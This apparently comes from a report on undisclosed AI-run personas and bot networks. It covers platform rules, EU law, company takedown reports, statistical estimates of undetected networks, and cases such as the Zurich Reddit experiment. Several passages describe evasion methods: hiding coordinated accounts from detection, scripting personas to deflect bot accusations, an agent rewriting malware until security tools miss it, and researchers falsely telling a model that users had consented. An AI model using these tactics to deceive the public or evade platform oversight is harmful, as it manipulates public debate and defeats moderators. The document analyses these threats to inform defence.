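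Meta also removed deception about "the popularity of content" from its list of inauthentic behavior, perhaps because its spam rules deal with fake engagement. Two hundred agents that only click "like" would now break the inauthentic behavior rule only if they deceive people about the identity or origin of an audience, which they arguably do.

### One fake nurse without a network

Suppose the campaign runs a single Facebook account for an invented nurse, and an AI agent writes all her posts. Her identity is false, and her generated face and plausible work schedule are fairly clearly methods of appearing authentic. Yet the account can't count as CIB, because CIB is a form of inauthentic behavior, which requires a network.

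She does break the rules on fake accounts. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* bans misrepresenting an identity to deceive others on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta considers signs such as misleading profile details and stock images. Facebook is stricter than the other two. It allows each person one account, under the name they use in everyday life, and bans accounts that represent a fictional character. Under *Account Integrity*, Meta may also ask for more information about an account that someone runs by automated means outside Meta's authorized routes.

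These rules are broad enough on paper, but enforcement is weaker. Meta takes down whole CIB networks, while it says it will seek more information before restricting a Facebook profile for using a false name. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta prioritizes fake accounts that seek to cause harm, many of which are spam accounts run for money. A fake account posing as a polite nurse who discusses night clinics would probably be a low priority.

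This matters more than it did when bots were crude. An operator using scripts needed hundreds of accounts to have any effect, so the operation was a network. An agent can keep up one believable account for months and answer everyone who replies to it, which may be enough to influence a town's Facebook group. The operator could also open one account on each of several platforms, and no platform would see more than one.

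### Automated accounts on other platforms

X allows automation but restricts how people do it. X's *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, forbid scripting the website, which means having software click through the pages as a person would. Developers have to use the official API, which connects programs directly to X and which X can monitor. Automated replies may go only to people who have invited them, for example by replying to the account first. A bot that writes its replies with AI also needs X's prior written approval. X bans automated likes, which the EU's marking duty does not cover.

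In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a policy for telling bots from people in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land (2026) reported. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an [App] label on their profiles. Some get the label when their developers register them, and others when Reddit identifies them as automated and notifies them. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit may also ask an account that behaves like a machine to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Unlabeled bots also risk a ban, according to Social Media Today.

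Reddit is ending public access to its Data API, which most honest bots use. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that apps that have not registered start to lose access on January 12, 2027, and that public access ends in March. Bots will have to move to Reddit's own developer platform or operate under a commercial agreement. Registered bots will then be easier to supervise, but the change will have little effect on covert operators, because an agent can use Reddit through a browser as a person does. Moderators will have to move the helper bots they rely on, and academic researchers will lose a way to study the site.

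TikTok's guidelines, as Social Media Today quotes them, "strictly prohibit automation tools, scripts, or other tricks designed to bypass our systems". It isn't clear whether "designed to bypass our systems" limits the ban to tools that evade TikTok's controls or describes what TikTok thinks all such tools are for. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bans using automatic systems to increase views, likes or comments. That could cover an agent that comments on its own, although the rule seems to be aimed at purchased popularity.

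### Labels and invented people

Reddit labels accounts, and X's *Developer Agreement* pages require automated accounts to carry a label. TikTok and YouTube mostly label content. Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, creators who repeatedly fail to disclose realistic synthetic material may lose their videos or their place in its revenue-sharing program. YouTube can also add the label itself when a file's metadata or its own classifiers indicate AI, according to PPC Land. These content labels don't help much with an agent that writes comments, because a comment is neither a video nor a realistic scene.

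Reddit's labels have the opposite gap. Reddit currently focuses on whether a person is behind the account and leaves AI-written text to each community's rules, so someone who pastes a model's arguments into Reddit all day under her own account needs no label.

Few platforms object to AI personas in themselves, and Meta has made some of its own. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of them, "Liv", presented itself on Facebook as a Black queer mother of two and drew accusations of "digital blackface" in January 2025. Meta had said that AI-generated personas would carry clear and persistent disclosures. A user who creates an ordinary Facebook profile for a fictional character therefore breaks the platform's rules, but Meta can offer such a character with a label.

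X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbids "manufactured identities" only when they are used to deceive or disrupt, and it lists AI-generated profile photos among the signs. YouTube is more lenient towards invented people than towards copies of real ones. Its *Impersonation policy* covers AI imitations of a real person's face or voice, even when the AI is disclosed, but it doesn't cover an invented person, such as a fictional nurse. In July 2026 YouTube made it harder to earn money from AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, as TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported, but it didn't ban them. Losing advertising income would hurt a content farm but wouldn't deter a campaign that pays to spread its message.

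### The four cases on the platforms

These platform rules don't affect the shop as long as Emma stays on its own website. If it wants her on social media, it can connect her to its business page through Meta's authorized routes, get X's approval, or register her with Reddit. Giving "Emma" a personal Facebook profile would break the rules and gain the shop very little.

The campaign's few hundred personas fit the definition of CIB almost perfectly. They also break X's rules, which limit one person to ten accounts, for different purposes, and forbid using several to engage with the same posts. X can suspend accounts permanently for a severe violation, but for a violation involving multiple accounts it may ask the owner to choose one to keep, so the campaign could still keep one persona, such as the nurse.

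Platform rules improve on the law most against the foreign network, because a platform can delete the network's accounts wherever the operators are. Meta and X both forbid operators to return under new accounts after a removal, but this only helps if the platform recognizes them.

Some platforms' rules restrict the resident who opposes the zoning plan more than the law does. She posts under her real name and controls a single account, so she isn't engaged in CIB, and a town's own forum may have no rule about agents. On X, though, she would need written approval for her agent, and it could not reply to neighbors who hadn't contacted it. On Reddit, her agent's account would need an [App] label. If forty residents sent similar agents into the same thread, the accounts might look like a coordinated network even though each agent had a different owner. X expressly allows people to coordinate authentically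 in support of a cause, but a moderator who sees only forty similar accounts may not be able to tell that the coordination is authentic.

### Testing whether platforms stop bots

Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, broke some of these rules to see what would happen. They opened accounts by hand on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn, then used a browser automation program to log in and post material made by OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL·E 3. They deliberately avoided the official APIs, as a malicious operator might, and checked the posts from June 10 to July 31, 2024.

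The bot eventually posted on all eight platforms. X took no action, although it already banned scripting its website. Moderators on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, didn't flag an account that wasn't marked as a bot. LinkedIn let the bot in on the first attempt. TikTok required the most puzzles to prove that the user was human, but it missed an unlabeled AI-made scene of the Cliffs of Moher. The researchers had uploaded the scene as a screen recording, which would not carry over any metadata identifying it as AI-made. On Reddit the bot posted only in the researchers' own private community, so it broke no rule.

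Meta's platforms were the hardest for the bot to join. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before allowing a fourth, and the Instagram suspensions also kept the bot off Threads. The researchers suspect that repeated logins in quick succession triggered the suspensions, perhaps along with the accounts' empty profiles. The committee that analyzed AB 410 cited the study as evidence that platforms could not detect such bots, a claim that leaves out the six suspensions. Still, the bot got onto both Facebook and Instagram within four attempts, and the researchers estimated that someone could repeat the process about a hundred times with a few hours' work.

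The experiment provides very little evidence about humanlike agents. For ethical reasons, nearly everything the bot posted was the word "test", and it never spoke to anyone. No platform could have recognized AI writing in one word, and no user had a reason to report it. So the experiment measured how well platforms blocked automated browsers in the summer of 2024. Several platforms have since changed their rules, and Reddit did not label most bots at the time.

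A better test would run accounts that hold conversations for months and count how many the platforms remove, but it would deceive members of the public. Radivojevic and colleagues planned to build a closed test site instead for that reason. Nobody seems to have published a newer comparison across platforms that solves this problem. The University of Zurich's experiment with undisclosed AI comments on Reddit came closer to real conditions, but it was designed to measure persuasion on one forum.

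### The EU's duty on the largest platforms

Platforms write their own rules and, in most places, decide how strictly to enforce them. The EU's Digital Services Act limits that freedom for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and LinkedIn. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services pose at least once a year, including risks to elections and public debate. They must consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service" affects those risks, and the Act's preamble gives fake accounts and bots as examples. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. Independent auditors review compliance every year, and the European Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

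This duty concerns a platform's systems as a whole. A platform with adequate precautions doesn't breach it by hosting even a few hundred undisclosed bots posing as nurses. The Act also doesn't require platforms to label bots. Its list of possible measures includes marking deceptive images, audio and video, but not text. A town forum is far too small for the duty to apply.

The Commission opened the case that bears most directly on inauthentic accounts in December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The case is against TikTok and partly concerns whether it dealt properly with the risk that coordinated fake activity or automation would manipulate its recommendations. It was still open at the end of 2025. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching other duties, through its paid verification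 marks, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data.

To fine a platform for mishandling fake accounts, the Commission would need some idea of how many a well-run platform should catch. Platforms can count the fake accounts they remove but not the ones they miss. Controlled tests are one of the few ways to estimate the number missed, and the test accounts would have to post more than the word "test".

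## What platform takedown reports show

Several companies publish takedown reports describing some of the networks of deceptive accounts they have found and removed, but nobody outside a platform can see how many fake accounts it misses. Meta has reported publicly on such threats since 2017. Its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, is the most useful edition for judging humanlike AI because it covers how the networks used AI. Most of its cases date from the first half of 2026.

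### AI in every network

Meta's investigators identified generative AI in every network that they described as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Some operators had used it only to generate profile photos, while others had built automated systems that produced text, images and video. One network promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. Its personas included "Ani", a probably AI-generated 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered honest opinions about Armenia. The operators made AI videos that matched their personas' profile photos, which Meta notes would once have taken a lot of manual work.

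Meta says it found the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, so mainly from how accounts acted and connected. It concludes that these methods still work against operations that use AI, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that fluent text and convincing faces did not hide these particular networks. For example, an Iranian network aimed at several African countries used personas that included nurses, like the campaign's invented ones. Meta found it even though its operators used proxy connections and clean devices so that the accounts would share few technical traces.

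But a search for suspicious behavior can only find networks that behave suspiciously. Meta would have published the same report, with the same conclusion, if it had missed ten more networks that behaved like ordinary users.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

AI quickly became common in these networks. Meta's report for early 2025 covered three networks, from China, Iran and Romania, and SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* notes AI-generated personas in the Chinese one. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covered AI threats in a separate chapter from the CIB cases. By August 2026, Meta was calling AI-made content a near-standard part of influence operations, up from an occasional tactic of the best-funded ones a year earlier.

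Some of that rise may come from closer inspection, since Meta can count only the AI it recognizes. In both 2025 and August 2026, Meta thought that AI made operations cheaper to run but that its own defenses were holding, though in 2026 it also warned that defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite".

The reports have also become less frequent. Meta's list shows that it published CIB reports almost every month for much of 2020 and 2021, moved to quarterly threat reports in 2022, and published nothing between May and December 2025. Some of the removals in the December report could therefore have been eight months old. Meta now reports twice a year and covers other threats alongside CIB. In the March 2026 edition, also titled Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), these included scams, apps that make fake nude images, and drug cartels. In the August edition, they included scams, terrorism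 and spyware.

At the end of 2024, according to Social Media Today, Meta had counted 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China since 2017. By August 2026 the totals were 53, 41 and 14, an increase of 27 networks in about a year and a half. This increase doesn't measure how much covert activity there is, because the totals are cumulative and how fast they rise depends on how hard Meta looks.

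### Mother and child accounts

The largest network in the August report resembles the invented campaign with its few hundred fake supporters. Meta traced it to individuals in Israel and removed 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Facebook pages. It judged the network to be a business that ran influence campaigns for several unnamed clients.

The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations, civic brands or political activists. The operators surrounded them with clusters of automated fake accounts. Software connected these fake accounts to an AI company's service, which wrote a comment to suit each post. The comments made the main accounts look popular, so that platforms would show their posts to more people. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, though it isn't clear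 how many of them were real.

The network used the same method to spread very different messages. It attacked candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, published partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and criticized the governments of Iran and Angola. A small cluster posted and commented about the New York mayoral race in local Facebook groups.

This is close to what Schroeder and colleagues warned about, because a comment written to fit the post above it lacks the repetition that used to give bots away. But Meta described the commenting accounts as fairly unsophisticated, and they were used to post praise. Hundreds of accounts that keep commenting on the same few brands form a pattern, however well written the comments are. A single fake persona, such as a nurse who chats with her neighbors for months, would leave much less of a pattern.

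### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia, where the company does not offer its service. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

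Most of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Its website claimed that its experts included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and it published a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong names. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT had written the posts advertising the site's articles, but not the articles themselves.

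OpenAI passed its information to Meta, which removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. Some used the identities of invented analysts, journalists and former officials, with AI-made photos and AI-made videos of them talking to the camera. The operators spent about $6,400 on advertising, paid in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Only about 200 accounts followed the pages. OpenAI found larger audiences on Telegram, where the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

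Outsiders have confirmed part of this. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor whom the institute listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that she had no association with it (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, reports that the site also listed at least three current or former experts from her think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute rejected the accusations, and its website stayed online.

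Anyone can check that the institute misrepresented its experts, but the link to Russia depends on data that only the companies hold, such as what the users typed and where they connected from. Meta also reported finding links to people in Russia, which adds some support, although it began from OpenAI's lead. OpenAI said it could not work out how the Russian users were related to a handful of people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

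The tip complicates Meta's claim about its methods. Behavioral and technical signals may well have confirmed the network and exposed more of it, but Meta already knew where to look. In its August report, Meta explains how it came across four of the nine numbered case studies. Three came from its own investigations and one from OpenAI. Nobody knows whether Meta would have found the Burke Institute's accounts unaided. The site had been publishing for most of a year by then.

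### What AI companies can see

A platform can examine an account once it exists, but an AI company can sometimes see the operator preparing it. Anthropic says it may see an operation that uses its model, Claude, while the operators are still building it, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. WDBO was reporting on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes nine influence operations. In some of them, operators created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people and pushed the same political view for a week. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) highlights another, in which Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

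Operators also upload internal documents to chatbots. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) examines two groups of users who were probably in China. One group, apparently staff at a private company working for provincial governments, posed as Americans who blamed data centers for their electricity bills. They had ChatGPT polish their work reports, one of which explained how to run Facebook personas with believable daily lives, keep backup accounts ready, and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI could therefore read a plan that Meta might eventually have inferred from the accounts' behavior.

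The strongest example is the Russian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. The operators used an invented woman to run the Social Research Center, a research platform in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local people who did research in good faith without knowing they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was the recruits' own work.

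A platform that examined the researchers would have found real people posting under their own names. Bot disclosure laws would not have covered their articles either. OpenAI could see the operation because the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains. OpenAI placed it in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade how far an operation spreads. It had never disrupted one at that level before. (People who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, so such documents are better evidence of what operators tried than of what they achieved.)

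In the simpler Iranian campaign, operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Like a reader in a comment thread, an editor who received one of those articles had a plausible text and no easy way to check its author.

AI companies' reports are incomplete too, because each company sees only the operators who use its own models. OpenAI has reported that China's strategy for covert online operations favors Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally, and OpenAI cannot see that use. It could not explain why the two Chinese groups used ChatGPT instead.

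The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI's June report covered campaigns against data centers, tariffs and OpenAI itself. The company has an interest in how the public sees data centers and OpenAI, though it also reported that the posts attracted almost no engagement.

Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok have published shorter reports on the influence networks they remove, usually giving the number of channels or accounts and the cause they promoted. These reports are useful for matching a network across platforms, but a set of prompts shows much more about how operators work. For that reason, Brandt wants AI companies to report as routinely as social media companies now do.

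### Are agents running these networks yet?

In August, Meta wrote that it had not yet seen hostile actors use autonomous AI "extensively at scale". That wording does not rule out trials, and the Israeli network's automatic comments were a step toward autonomous use. Meta's statement would be weak evidence on its own, because Meta would be least likely to notice an agent that kept human hours and talked to a few people at a time.

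AI companies have seen some people use AI as an office tool while still doing much of the work themselves. The Chinese staff whom OpenAI caught asked for code to automate logins and for help with chores such as extracting usernames from lists. The Burke Institute's promoters generated posts one at a time.

Candid.Technology describes a 2025 operation that Anthropic uncovered, which went further. A commercial service serving at least four campaigns kept records of each persona's traits, past engagement and favorite themes across many accounts. The operators had instructed the accounts to respond with humor or sarcasm when accused of being bots. This is a sensible tactic, since many real people would also joke, and it avoids a flat denial that a model might refuse to give.

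Hackers are ahead of propagandists in automating their operations with AI. Anthropic found that AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations in its September report. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. The equivalent on social media would be an agent that detects a suspension, works out the likely cause and rebuilds the persona differently. Meta's August cases include nothing like that, but the espionage group shows that at least one state-linked actor can already build a loop that detects failure and adapts.

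### Doppelganger keeps coming back

Removal is the main penalty platforms can impose, so it matters whether removed operators stay away. Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for imitating the websites of real news outlets, has returned after being removed. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company.

By late 2024 its activity on Meta's platforms had become crude. It ran large numbers of ads with a little text over an image, no link and no attempt to build an audience, and Meta's automated systems usually blocked them before anyone saw them. The ads suddenly stopped in late January 2026. They returned in March, now targeting Hungary ahead of its election, and by late May they were aimed at France and Germany again.

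Meanwhile the people behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns that looked different. One network of ten Facebook accounts, seven pages and four Instagram accounts promoted invented news brands and had about 1,300 followers. Another, run by the state-linked organization ANO Dialog with a Russian public relations firm, distributed opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova through an invented research institute. It then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics, which misrepresents public opinion more seriously than a fake comment does.

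The operation appeared on a large scale on X in October, according to *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that investigates online threats. More than 50 fake personas posted in bursts timed to the second, and more than 1,000 other accounts reposted them into unrelated conversations an estimated 150,000 times in three days. The posts linked to copies of French and Israeli news sites. The operators had registered those copies in May 2025 and held them back for 17 months, even though governments had by then sanctioned Doppelganger and seized domains.

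By October 10, X's suspensions had removed about three-quarters of the reposts. That was quick, but the operators had created most of the reposting accounts in bulk on October 5. Operators lose little when a platform suspends an account after a few days if they built it to last only that long. The posts were not at all humanlike and attracted little genuine engagement.

Meta accepts that enforcement mostly displaces such actors and rarely eliminates them, but argues that constant pressure makes their campaigns smaller and worse. The low follower counts fit that account, though no one can know what Doppelganger would have achieved if platforms had left it alone. If the goal is to make deception more expensive, the takedowns are probably a partial success. How long that lasts depends on how much it costs to replace a removed persona, and AI lowers that cost.

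Operators can also switch AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

Returning operators also distort the totals. Meta counts networks, and one organization can be behind several, so the 53 Russian networks it counted do not represent 53 separate operators.

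### How many networks escape?

All of these reports cover only detected activity. The twelve CIB networks for which Meta gave account numbers in August had 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, 1,259 of them in the Israeli network. For comparison, Meta (2026) reported in a filing under the EU's disinformation code that it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025.

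Meta also estimates how many ordinary fake accounts remain, and put them at about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter. Such estimates depend on human reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in measured nudity and bullying largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organized their work. The 5% figure would leave out any humanlike fakes that reviewers can't recognize. Meta's threat reports include no such estimate for CIB networks.

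Biologists count the fish in a lake with a standard method for estimating totals from incomplete searches. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more and see what share is marked. If 40% are, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake.

The same arithmetic works for networks if two organizations search independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform finds 40 networks, an AI company finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The platform has found 12 of the AI company's 30, or 40%. If that is also its success rate overall, its 40 networks are 40% of the total, so there are about 100:

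40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the two have found 58 different networks, so about 42 have escaped both. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate by about fifteen in either direction.

The bigger problem is the assumption that every network is equally easy to find. Both searches tend to catch careless operators, which increases the overlap and makes each search look more thorough than it is. Suppose there are 250 networks, 50 run by careless operators and 200 by careful ones. The platform catches 60% of the careless networks and the AI company catches 40%, but each catches only 5% of the careful ones.

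| | Networks that exist | Platform finds | AI company finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Careful | 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 250 | 40 | 30 | 12 or 13 |

The two organizations would see almost the same figures as before and again estimate about 100 networks, when the true number is 250. In the extreme case, where some networks are invisible to both, adding a thousand of them would not change any of the organizations' figures. Humanlike agents would probably add to the careful group, particularly if their operators run open-weight models.

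Tips also lower the estimate. If the platform found six of the twelve shared networks only because the AI company told it where to look, those six don't show how well the platform searches on its own. Without them, the platform has 34 finds of its own and an overlap of six, and the estimate rises to 170. The Burke Institute is a real example.

The formula can also give a total that is too high. A platform sees only its own site and an AI company only its own customers, so their lists may hardly overlap even if each searches well. Comparing the lists also requires establishing whether one company's "Dark Clark" is the network that another company describes under a different name.

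For these reasons, nobody can calculate from the published reports how many networks exist. The reports would be much more useful if companies stated how they first found each network, as Meta did for four of nine, and when its operators opened the accounts. The dates would show how long networks survive before discovery. If that time grew each year, it would be an early sign that humanlike AI was helping networks avoid detection.

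Selection also affects what people conclude about influence. DiResta notes that AI can make campaigns bigger and better, but that whether they change public opinion is still an open question. Most of the operations in these reports reached few people, but that doesn't answer the question, because operators who are bad at hiding may also be bad at persuading. On the other hand, a network with a large audience has more people who might report it, so the networks that escape detection may be small.

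### Fewer people looking

Outside searchers provide leads and a check on the companies' own counts, but there are now fewer of them. In 2025 the US government disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department office that tracked foreign information manipulation, and cut back the center that Brandt had directed. The National Science Foundation canceled grants for misinformation research, which had paid for some of the academic work on such networks.

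AI companies have filled part of the gap, as the Burke Institute case shows, but they search only among their own customers, and no one requires them to share what they find. Meta's future reports could therefore describe fewer networks only because fewer people sent it leads, and readers could not tell that from a real decline.

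## Undisclosed AI in real public debates

Takedown reports cover only what the companies caught. Other cases came to light because an operator confessed, or because officials and journalists checked where large numbers of messages had come from. These cases are few, and in several it is uncertain whether AI wrote anything. But they show how long a deception can last before anyone notices, and in one case the operators disclosed how many accounts they had used.

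### Invented lives on r/changemyview

The best-documented case is an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that shift their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich replied to 1,061 of these posts with AI-written comments. They did not tell the posters, the volunteer moderators or Reddit.

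The researchers describe their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalized replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

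The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, and some claimed personal experiences or identities. One account described surviving statutory rape at 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" that algorithms and media companies had made Black Lives Matter go viral, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

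The researchers also told their model that the users "have provided informed consent", though none had. The statement appeared in their instructions for guessing people's traits, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprinted. A model can't check a statement like that, which is one more reason not to rely on the model to refuse such requests.

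Posters awarded a delta to 18% of the personalized comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model. The rate for direct replies by humans was about 3%. Only about 2% of the forum's experienced debaters had a better record than the personalized comments. Personalizing meant guessing people's traits, which later caused much of the anger, but the one-point difference between personalized and generic comments could easily be chance.

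These rates probably overstate how many minds the comments changed. The researchers analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts because the rest had disappeared. If people who weren't persuaded were likelier to delete their posts, the measured rate would be too high. A delta is also easy to give, and nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought. More importantly for disclosure rules, the researchers had no group of comments labeled as AI, so they can't tell how much of the comments' success depended on hiding that AI wrote them. They also didn't compare comments that included an invented life story with those that only made an argument.

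### Who noticed

The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might be behind the comments. But Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers had created, hiding their posts from other people without telling the owner. The figure of 21 comes from the researchers, as reported in a copy of 404 Media's article on Administrata, and it matches the 13 accounts that were still active when the moderators listed them.

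But Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of the experiment only after it ran. So the filters had removed more than half of the accounts without anyone at Reddit realizing they were connected. Spam filters mostly react to how accounts behave, so a ban doesn't mean that Reddit had recognized the writing as AI. The remaining accounts carried on, and the accounts together collected more than 10,000 karma points, Reddit's measure of reputation.

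The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, about four months after it began, when the researchers wrote to them as part of the approved study plan. They complained to the university, waited for its answer and told members in late April in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Someone who had argued with one of the accounts in November could therefore have gone five months without knowing about the experiment.

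Reddit banned the remaining accounts, announced "formal legal demands" and promised to get better at detecting inauthentic content. The university's response was milder at first. Its ethics commission told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights at minimal risk. Within days the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university had opened an investigation. The commission had advised the researchers beforehand to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

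The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had measured persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. A downloaded copy works for measuring persuasion, but it can't show whether Reddit would notice the accounts, which turned out to be the most useful thing the experiment showed. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). That harm doesn't depend on how persuasive the comments were. A real rape survivor who posts there may now be suspected of being a bot.

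California's law would not have covered the experiment, because the accounts weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election. Article 50 was not yet in force. Today it would probably require a label on comments about public matters, since nobody took public responsibility for them, unless the Act's research exclusion applied. But a moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts broke Reddit's site-wide rule against misleading impersonation. The forum itself also bans undisclosed AI. The operators were penalized only because they had identified themselves.

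### Twenty thousand emails about gas appliances

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. The district had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. Its spokesperson called that "an unusually high number" in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

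The agency's staff contacted a sample of the people named on the comments, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or knew nothing of the message. The Los Angeles Times then used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the version of its investigation in Government Technology. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026) reported that by February 2026, eight months after the vote, environmental groups were asking the state's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

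Attribution was easier here than on social media because a public agency has to keep its mail and show it to people who ask, and a commercial supplier has a name and clients. It is harder to establish what the AI did. If it helped real opponents of the rules word their letters, the letters still represent people, but they raise the same problem the council had with the forty residents and their agents. If it attached letters to people who had never heard of the rules, the campaign forged their opinions. The three denials show that some of the comments were forged, but not how many.

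It isn't clear whether the emails decided the vote, either. The rules would have passed if two members had switched their votes, but board members can oppose an expensive change for their own reasons. Planning Magazine, which writes for city planners, treats the emails as decisive, while the Los Angeles Times wrote only that they "may have swayed" the agency.

California's bot law doesn't cover the campaign, because a board's decision is not an election. SB 1159, the bill to reserve public comment for humans and legal entities, responded to this gap. In Europe, Article 50 would have required only that the provider add a machine-readable mark, because an email to an agency is neither a conversation nor text published for the public. No platform was involved, so platform rules against inauthenticity didn't apply. Laws against using other people's names may be the best remedy, and they apply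 whether or not a machine did the writing.

### A flood of answers about vapes

Less than two years earlier, in October 2023, the British government opened a consultation on a "smokefree generation" and youth vaping that drew a cruder flood of bot responses. The Department of Health and Social Care classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the first detailed study of the episode, which Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published in October 2026.

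Bots targeted a question about restricting disposable vapes in the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, and would have reversed its result. With their responses included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported them. The department discarded the bot responses and counted the nearly 28,000 others, and the restrictions became law.

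The bots were easy to spot. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two answered only the same three questions, and none wrote any free text. The department said such responses often came in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses. It also found answers that a person filling in the form by hand could not have produced.

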